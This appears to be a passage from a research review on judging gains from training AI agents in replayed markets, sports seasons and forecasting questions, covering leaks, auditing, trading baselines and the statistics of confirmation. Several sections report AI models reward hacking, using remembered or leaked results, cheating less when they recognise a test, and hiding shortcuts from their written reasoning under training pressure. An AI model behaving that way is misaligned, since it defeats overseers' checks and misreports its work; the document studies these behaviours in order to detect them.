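What counts as an exploit depends on what the designer meant to allow. KellyBench requires at least one bet per matchday so that agents keep working on their models. In one run, GPT-5.4 decided that it couldn't beat the odds and then bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. Grady and colleagues explicitly allow penny bets as a way to preserve capital, so this wasn't an exploit, even though it looks like a way around the rule. Builders who write down what they allow before training will have fewer arguments about whether an agent's behavior was an exploit.

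### Auditing actions and code

An audit should begin with facts that a program can check. For a betting or trading agent, the builder can save the strategy code at every step, rerun it, and list the bets that differ from its recommendations. If those bets win much more often than the others, the agent may be using information that its code doesn't have. This check catches an agent that overrides its model based on what it remembers, but not one that built what it remembers into the model, as with the rule about goals. To catch the second kind, a person has to check whether each setting follows from data available before the season.

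In the financial benchmark by Cao and colleagues, the log of an agent's tool calls can cause a check to fail but not to pass. Agents earn credit only for the data, code and results they deliver, so they gain nothing by making the log look tidy.

Some apparent cheating starts with a bug in the environment. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, by Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes environments that fail to reset fully, leaving files from one episode in the next. In a replay this is a severe leak. KellyBench saves the latest results to a folder after every matchday. If a similar environment did not clear that folder between episodes, the second episode would start with the whole season's results on disk, and the agent could find them just by opening its data folder, as it is supposed to do.

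Auriel W recommends reading trajectories and sorting failures by whether the model or the environment caused them. If the environment causes more than 5% of episodes to fail, the builder should repair it before training further. This threshold is a rule of thumb from practice, and it is too high for leaks because an agent can learn to seek out a leak that first appears in far fewer episodes.

### Language models as auditors

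Training runs produce too many trajectories for people to read, so builders often ask a language model to look for faults. The model may flag sound trajectories as well as faulty ones. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 48 pairs of backtests. The backtests in each pair differed in one detail, which made one of them flawed. The flaws included lookahead, survivorship bias, overlapping labels and unrealistic trading costs.

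The main auditor was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which read the code under three different prompts.

| Prompt | Flawed backtests it caught | Clean backtests it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Find any faults | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| The same, with a list of possible flaws | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| The list, plus a warning that clean backtests are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the first prompt, the auditor flagged a larger share of clean backtests than of flawed ones. At these rates, if one backtest in ten were flawed, only 8% of the flagged backtests would have a flaw, compared with about a third of those the auditor passed, so a builder would do better to ignore the flags.

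In many false alarms, the auditor mistook a safeguard for the flaw it prevents. It would cite a line that set realistic trading costs as evidence of unrealistic costs, or a correctly purged split as evidence of overlapping labels. Without the list, it also caught only one of six cases of a less familiar flaw, in which the code's preprocessing had used the full record, such as by scaling data with an average that included later values.

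The warning did not work for every model. With the third prompt, GPT-4.1 mini still flagged eight clean backtests and GPT-4o mini flagged 38, although both caught all 48 flawed ones. The role in the prompt also affected the results. When Ulesov and colleagues called DeepSeek V4 Flash a risk manager, it flagged six clean backtests and missed two flawed ones.

The models tested are small or older, the backtests are synthetic, and there are only six examples of each flaw, so the rates may not apply to a current frontier model reading a long trajectory. Half of the test set was clean, which also favors a prompt that says clean backtests are common. However, a builder can easily adapt the design to test an auditor before relying on it, by giving it pairs of the environment's own trajectories, one with a planted leak and one without, and counting missed leaks and false alarms.

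### Planting false outcomes

A planted false outcome can make cheating visible in the agent's bets, without relying on an auditor's interpretation. The builder leaves a file of invented results for upcoming matches in the sandbox and checks whether the agent bets on them. Suppose there are 20 false results, and an honest agent would back each one with a probability of 20%. If its choices are independent, the chance that it backs at least 12 is about 1 in 10,000. An agent that backs that many has almost certainly used the file, even if it gives other reasons for its bets.

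Changing the results can't show whether an agent remembers the real ones, because the agent places each bet before it sees the result. Changed results could be useful in training, though, because remembering the real season would no longer help the agent win bets. The builder would have to alter the league table and player statistics to match.

The false file should be used only in tests with a frozen policy, because an agent that sees it during training may learn to tell false files from real ones rather than to leave both alone.

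No published work seems to have tested false outcomes in a replay environment. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes a related idea for coding tasks, which is to include a few easily hackable problems in an evaluation to detect when a model starts to exploit them. It does not yet report how well this works.

Cheating is harder to detect when models recognise that they are being tested, and this is a growing problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

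Fable 5.2 exploited a weak grader on an ordinary coding task where nothing looked like a trap, though the experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative. In some other runs, the model described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A low cheating rate on obvious traps may partly reflect models getting better at recognizing tests, so a planted file should look as if someone left it there by accident.

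### Reasoning that leaves out the shortcut

GPT-5.4's remark about Burnley and City was easy to find because the model wrote it down, but training can remove such remarks without removing the behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less common in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

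Someone who searched the reasoning for signs of hacking would have concluded that hacking was declining. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that direct pressure caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

Training in a replay environment can also teach an agent to hide its use of remembered results if the reward depends on its written reasoning. KellyBench has an optional training signal, off by default, in which a language model penalises departures from a rules-based strategy. If that judge reads the agent's reasoning, the agent can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the results it remembers. TEMPO penalises facts from after the cutoff date in a model's written evidence, so the model can avoid the penalty in the same way. It is safer to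 keep the reasoning out of the reward and use it only for monitoring.

Even then, the absence of incriminating remarks is weak evidence that an agent did not use its memory. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that their audits would fail with agents that can hide their intentions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of their five models, may already have had some of that ability. Cheng points out that it can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Gemini is unlikely to have hidden much use of memory in KellyBench, but the evidence for that is mainly its heavy losses, not the absence of incriminating remarks.

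### Whether the habit spreads

A model that learns to exploit one environment may behave worse elsewhere. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises the two main experiments on this effect. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about reward hacking, then trained it in the company's real coding environments. After the model learned to hack, it also behaved worse on all their tests of other misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

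Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models and programming-contest problems. The models consistently learned to hack, but hacking led to other misconduct only in some tests, such as those for disrupting a monitor or framing a colleague, and not reliably across models or runs. When training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the models hacked while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem. Unfaithful reasoning can therefore arise even when no penalty targets the reasoning directly.

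Two other studies trained models on examples of hacking instead of letting them discover it through reward. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking did serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for hacking to carry over. EleutherAI trained models on 13 types of coding exploit and tested them on 13 new types. When not prompted to look for exploits, GPT-OSS models used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. Whether hacking generalises to new tasks therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

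None of these experiments used an environment that replays markets, sports seasons or resolved questions. The closest evidence from a replay environment is Gui's finding that coding models kept searching for later fixes in a cleaned sandbox. At most, this suggests that the habit carried over to similar tasks, not to sabotage or deception in general.

The three ways of using a leak do not all carry the same risk. A small trading network that responds to a faulty column has no wider behaviour to corrupt. A language model that searches for answers it was told not to use is much closer to the coding experiments. Using memory could resemble either case, depending on the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the spread can be prevented by "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable. An environment that forbids the use of memory but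 still rewards it does the opposite, because each such reward also rewards disobedience. Whether this makes a model less obedient elsewhere is untested, but the possibility is a good reason not to train on KellyBench's old seasons if the only protection is an instruction not to use memory.

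## Judging a reported gain and confirming it on later events

Someone who reads about a gain can seldom search the sandbox or read the agent's commands. They usually get scores from before and after training and a short description of the test. They can still judge how much of the gain might be skill by asking a few questions about the scores and the test.

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a language-model agent on a replay of US stocks from 2015 to 2024 and tests it on 2025. The company reports that training raised the agent's 2025 return from 12% to 22%, averaged over 20 random seeds.

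### What a simple baseline would have earned

Suppose an index fund returned 18% in 2025, and an equal investment in every stock in the environment returned 20%. The untrained agent returned 12%, less than both, and the trained agent returned 22%, more than both. Eight points of the ten-point gain therefore only brought the agent up to the return from buying and holding every stock. The equal investment is the fairer baseline, because survivorship bias in the stock list raises its return as well as the agent's.

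Wang's study of trading agents includes several such baselines. It covers 91 runs of six models from four companies in the three market periods described earlier. The agents can hold up to ten of 56 large stocks, cannot bet on falling prices, and pay trading costs. The table gives average returns for three of the models, run with names and dates hidden.

| | 2020, crash and rebound | 2022, falling market | 2026, rising market |
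|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| All 56 stocks equally | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |

The trend-following rule, which trades when moving averages cross, made more than any of the six models in 2020 and 2026. Much of its 67.4% return came from trading a list of companies that are large today, but the agents could buy the same stocks.

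### How much of the gain is market exposure

In 2022 the models lost far less than the index fund. That looks like skill until one learns that the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks on average. To separate stock-picking from exposure to the market, analysts fit a regression to the agent's returns:

$$R_s - R_f = \alpha + \beta\,(R_m - R_f) + \varepsilon$$

$R_s$ is the agent's return, $R_m$ the market's, $R_f$ the risk-free rate, and $\varepsilon$ the remaining fluctuation. Beta ($\beta$) measures market exposure. With a beta of 0.5, the agent tends to gain or lose half a percent when the market gains or loses one percent. Alpha ($\alpha$) is the average return that market exposure does not explain, and investors often treat it as a measure of skill.

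In the invented claim, suppose the risk-free rate was 4% and training raised the agent's beta from 0.5 to 1.1. Exposure alone would then have earned

$$4 + 0.5 \times 14 = 11\% \quad \text{before training and} \quad 4 + 1.1 \times 14 = 19.4\% \quad \text{after it}$$

Alpha rose from 1.0% to 2.6%. Holding more of a rising market produced 8.4 points of the ten-point gain, and only the other 1.6 points could be skill. If the market had trailed the risk-free rate by 14 points, the same change in beta would have reduced the return by 8.4 points. An agent trained mostly on rising years may well learn to hold more stock, since doing so earned more reward in those years.

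Wang uses four factors instead of one, adding the returns of small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run's alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2% a year, so an agent with a true alpha of 7% would usually have failed the test too. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a typical agent in this group is unlikely to have had a useful edge.

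The individual trades give a similar result. Across 9,101 purchases and sales, the agents' choices earned 0.10% less than the index fund over the next five days, with an interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. Wang also compared the runs with random versions, which replaced each stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The runs ranked at the 54th percentile on average, and an agent without skill should rank at the 50th.

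A regression that assumes a single beta for the whole year can count losses from bad market timing as negative alpha, even if the agents chose their stocks well. The agents timed the market badly in 2020, with 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

The study tested small and mid-size models that were prompted but not trained for trading and were given only public prices and headlines, so it does not rule out that training could produce alpha. A positive alpha after training would not be enough to show that it had, because leaked information about individual stocks also raises alpha.

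### How many histories lie behind it

The company averaged over 20 seeds, but all 20 agents traded the same year. Let $H$ be the number of independent periods, $n$ the number of seeds in each, $\sigma_h$ the variation of the gain between periods, and $\sigma_s$ its variation between seeds. The standard error of the average gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_h^2}{H} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{Hn}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_h$ is 6 percentage points and $\sigma_s$ is 5. With one year and 20 seeds, the standard error is 6.1 points, and with 200 seeds it is still 6.0. Spreading the original 20 runs over five separate years would reduce it to 2.9. The 1.6-point gain in alpha is far too small to distinguish from zero with one year of data. KellyBench has the same limitation, because its 25 runs all cover a single football season.

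In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Comparing models on one run each could therefore easily rank them in the wrong order.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, examined how short tests affect published results. Earlier papers had tested the agents TradingAgents on three stocks for three months, and FinMem and FinAgent on five and six stocks, respectively, for six months. Li, Kim and colleagues built a backtesting system, FINSABER, that covers about twenty years and includes companies that later left the stock market. They first repeated FinMem's six-month test, from October 2022 to April 2023, and then extended it. The table gives Sharpe ratios. The six-month rows use GPT-4o-mini,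 and the last two rows are averages over stocks that FINSABER selected anew in each period from the companies then in the S&P 500.

| Test | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, six months | −0.34 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Tesla, long record | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Netflix, six months | 1.33 | 1.70 | 0.49 |
| Netflix, long record | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| Five random stocks | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
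| Stocks with strong past returns | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Both agents seemed to do very well on Tesla for six months because they avoided part of a fall in the share price. Over the long record, their advantage almost disappeared. On the broader selections, holding the stocks was clearly better. Neither agent had a significant alpha, although FinAgent's was 6.6% a year on the stocks with strong past returns.

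FinMem's results on Microsoft stock show how fragile a gain measured over a short period can be. Its developers reported a return of 23% over six months. For the same six months, Li, Kim and colleagues got 13% with GPT-4o and −7% with GPT-4o-mini. In *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) point out that the return became −22% in a slightly different period of about eight months, with trading costs included. They see this as consistent with overfitting, but one stock over eight months could produce such a swing by chance.

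Li, Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents take too much risk in bear markets, but this conclusion depends on a single crash. They define a bear market as a calendar year in which the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, and in the twenty years from 2004 to 2023, only 2008 meets that definition.

The study's main result is more reliable, because the models did worse than buying and holding even though they may have memorized part of the test period, which should have helped them. However, the study tested only two agents, with models that are now old.

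### What costs take away

Suppose the company's returns leave out trading costs. The untrained agent replaced its whole portfolio four times in 2025, and the trained agent did so twelve times. If each replacement costs 0.1%, trading costs reduce the untrained agent's return by 0.4 points and the trained agent's by 1.2, and the gain in alpha shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.8.

Trading costs can determine the result for an agent that trades daily. Nguyen and Pham estimate that costs of 0.1% to 0.2% for each purchase and sale add up to 25 to 50 percentage points a year, as a simple sum over 252 trading days. With compounding, an agent that replaces its whole portfolio every day loses 22% to 40% of its capital to costs in a year. Nguyen and Pham also note that two of the best-known results, a 405% return over three years for HedgeAgents and 114% over about 18 months for FinCon, are before costs.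 Xia and colleagues found that 47 of the 80 systems they reviewed explicitly included trading costs.

### After the cutoff, and on other tasks

Suppose the agent's language model has a knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2025. The reader can ask for the gain in each half of 2025. If training added 1.4 points of alpha after costs in the first half and reduced it by 0.6 points in the second, the whole gain came from months the model may remember, though luck could easily produce the same pattern over such short periods. Comparing the trained agent with the untrained one isolates what training changed, because both have the same memory and faced the same markets.

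A model that does not use its memory of past events before reinforcement learning may still learn to use it during training. In Wang's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses about how stocks had moved in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its cutoff. Seeing the companies' names did not improve its forecasts for 2022, but training on that year could change that.

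Holding out a test year does not rule out lookahead leakage. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the agent develops a strategy for Chinese stocks with feedback from 2022 and 2023, then freezes it for a single test on 2024. This prevents repeated tuning on the test year, and the score includes trading costs and the effect of orders on prices. But a model released in 2026 may have been trained on a great deal of text about 2024.

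The last check is whether the gain also appears on other kinds of tasks. If the agent learned to weigh evidence better, it should also improve on another country's stocks or on questions about company earnings. The second task must not share the first one's flaws, because an agent that learned to exploit a leaky search tool will improve on any task where it has that tool.

Good evidence of such transfer is scarce. Paleka and colleagues note that models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with unusually many dog breeds, still learned visual features that were useful elsewhere, but they know of little comparable evidence for forecasting benchmarks. Turtel and colleagues' gain carried over from generated questions to Metaculus, but both tasks involve estimating the probability of an event. Chandak and colleagues' advantage over gpt-oss-120b did not extend to yes-or-no questions.

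### Tests in live markets

A forward test uses events that happen after the developer has stopped changing the agent, so the agent can't remember them from training or find them through a faulty search filter. Several live arenas now provide such tests for trading agents. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes one called Alpha Arena, which has run two seasons. The American lab Nof1 gives each of several frontier models real money to trade without human help, and publishes the gains and losses.

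The largest live record so far is discouraging. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) followed two groups of agents that their own company operates. In the first group, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026, and about 16% finished with a profit. Fees of 2.3% per trade made it difficult to profit.

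The second group traded cryptocurrency contracts from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. By late July it had lost \$217,000, and it would still have lost \$148,000 without fees. In the four days to 15 August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent better traders, but the simulation ignored the agents' effect on prices, which should have made their results look better.

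Thousands of agents do not provide thousands of independent tests, because many may make the same trade. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in the first group bought the same coin within an hour. Most of the agents ran on mid-size Qwen models, so their results provide little evidence about the best current models. Live data also need careful handling. Barton and colleagues retracted three of their own earlier results, including an apparent trading advantage caused by a timestamp error.

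A live test also cannot be repeated. As Wang points out, a model released next year can never trade live on the days the current leaderboard covers. Comparing an agent before and after training therefore requires running both versions on the same days.

### How long a forward test takes

Since an annual Sharpe ratio measured over $y$ years has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, a true ratio of $S$ gives an expected t-statistic (the ratio divided by its standard error) of

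$$t = S\sqrt{y}$$

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as significant. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would be glad to have, needs four years of data for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. Even then, the measured t-statistic has about a 50% chance of reaching 2, since it is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. An 80% chance requires an expected t-statistic of about 2.84.

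| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Recording returns every minute instead of every day does not shorten the wait to confirm a gain, because the Sharpe ratio per minute is smaller than the ratio per day, which offsets the larger number of returns. After one year, the 95% interval for an annualized Sharpe ratio is about $2 \times 1.96 = 3.9$ units wide. Wang found a median width of 3.9 across 26 leaderboard entries.

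Nguyen and Pham list live Sharpe ratios of 1.76 and 2.02 for QuantAgents, which traded Chinese and Hong Kong stocks from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. That period is at most nine months, so the standard error of each ratio is at least 1.15 and the t-statistics are at most about 1.5 and 1.8. Both markets also rose sharply in September 2024, so part of the return may come from market exposure.

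Confirming an improvement usually takes longer than confirming that an agent makes money at all. Suppose training raises the true Sharpe ratio from 0.7 to 1.0, and the two versions' returns have a correlation of 0.9. After $y$ years, the standard error of the difference is roughly $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)/y}$, so the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after about nine years. Confirming the company's remaining 0.8 points of alpha would take $(2 \times 6/0.8)^2 = 225$ years if the difference varies by 6 points from year to year. Neither a forward test nor a backtest on a realistic amount of data can confirm a gain that small.

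### Why short questions settle matters faster

A forecasting agent can answer hundreds of unrelated questions in a month. Suppose training lowers its squared error by 0.01 on average, and the improvement on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. The number of independent questions needed for an expected t-statistic of 2 is

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.01}\right)^2 = 400$$

At 50 resolved questions a week, that takes eight weeks. Confirming an improvement of only 0.002, the margin of Afifi and colleagues' model, would still take 10,000 questions.

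Questions about the same events undo part of this advantage. If they come in groups of $m$, and the improvements within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ questions are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 400 questions are worth 108, and the test needs 1,480 questions, or about 30 weeks. That is still much faster than four years of trading. It is worse if one large event affects everything. With a correlation of just 0.05 between all the questions, no number of them is worth more than 20 independent ones. Only questions from other periods would then help.

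ForecastBench is a benchmark that asks about future events. Paleka and colleagues cite a breakdown of its 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A model that misjudges whether a war is spreading may get many of these questions wrong together.

When many questions depend on the same event, a reckless agent can outrank more accurate ones. If 100 questions all depend on an election with two equally likely winners, an honest agent forecasts 50% on each and has a squared error of 0.25. An agent that treats one candidate's win as certain has an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, twice the honest agent's error. Yet against nine honest agents, it comes first half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately answered to maximise the chance of winning. They recommend testing over several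 separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that one election affects only one period.

Because an agent can also copy a prediction market's odds, Paleka and colleagues suggest showing every agent the odds and measuring how much each agent improves on them. To support a final claim, they recommend trying to profit by trading on such a market.

### Whether a shared leak preserves the ranking

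Benchmark users mostly want to know which model is better, and a leak that helps every model may not change the ranking, so these requirements may be stricter than a benchmark needs. Paleka and colleagues accept that some flaws may leave the ranking intact, such as questions whose answers follow from how the builder chose them, but warn that models may exploit a flaw to different degrees.

Leaked answers can change the ranking of two agents if one finds more of them than the other. Suppose agent A has a squared error of 0.200 without leakage and agent B has 0.210, and the search tool reveals the answer to 10% of questions. If both agents find every leaked answer, their errors fall to 0.180 and 0.189, and A stays ahead. If A finds only half of them while B finds them all, A's error is 0.190 and B ranks first.

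Li, Wang and Ma's ranking of eleven models by Sharpe ratio stayed much the same after the models' cutoffs, which gives the argument some support. Persistent exposure could explain part of that stability, since a model that always holds more stock will rank high whenever the market rises. A better test would rank many models by alpha in a replay and again on later events, over several periods.

The argument is much weaker for a gain from training. That comparison is between the same model before and after it trained in the environment, and the training may teach it to exploit the leak. A builder who wants to rely on the argument should use the methods in the earlier sections to count how often each version used leaked information, and show that the rate did not rise.

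### Whether an inflated score can hide a useful skill

An environment can also teach useful skills even if its scores are too high. For example, training in KellyBench would probably teach an agent to use the betting tools correctly, which about half the runs failed to do. That skill doesn't depend on who won in 2023. Wang found that agents with no stock-picking skill could still follow instructions well. A rule to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain lowered the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio in stocks by 30 points, in all six comparisons. An agent that reliably carries out someone else's strategy is useful, but you couldn't tell this from its own returns.

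The results from earlier sections are mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 could fix most bugs without looking up the solutions, but Chandak and colleagues' model got worse at forecasting when its training questions leaked their answers.

To support the claim, a builder could train one copy of the model in the original environment and another in a cleaned version, then compare both with the untrained model on later events. If the first copy improves nearly as much as the second, the leak did little harm. A third copy, trained with the outcomes shuffled between questions, would help identify what kind of skill the model gained. That copy can still learn to use the tools and submit valid answers, but it can't learn which evidence predicts events. Shuffled outcomes also teach a model to ignore the evidence, so the comparison still needs the untrained model.
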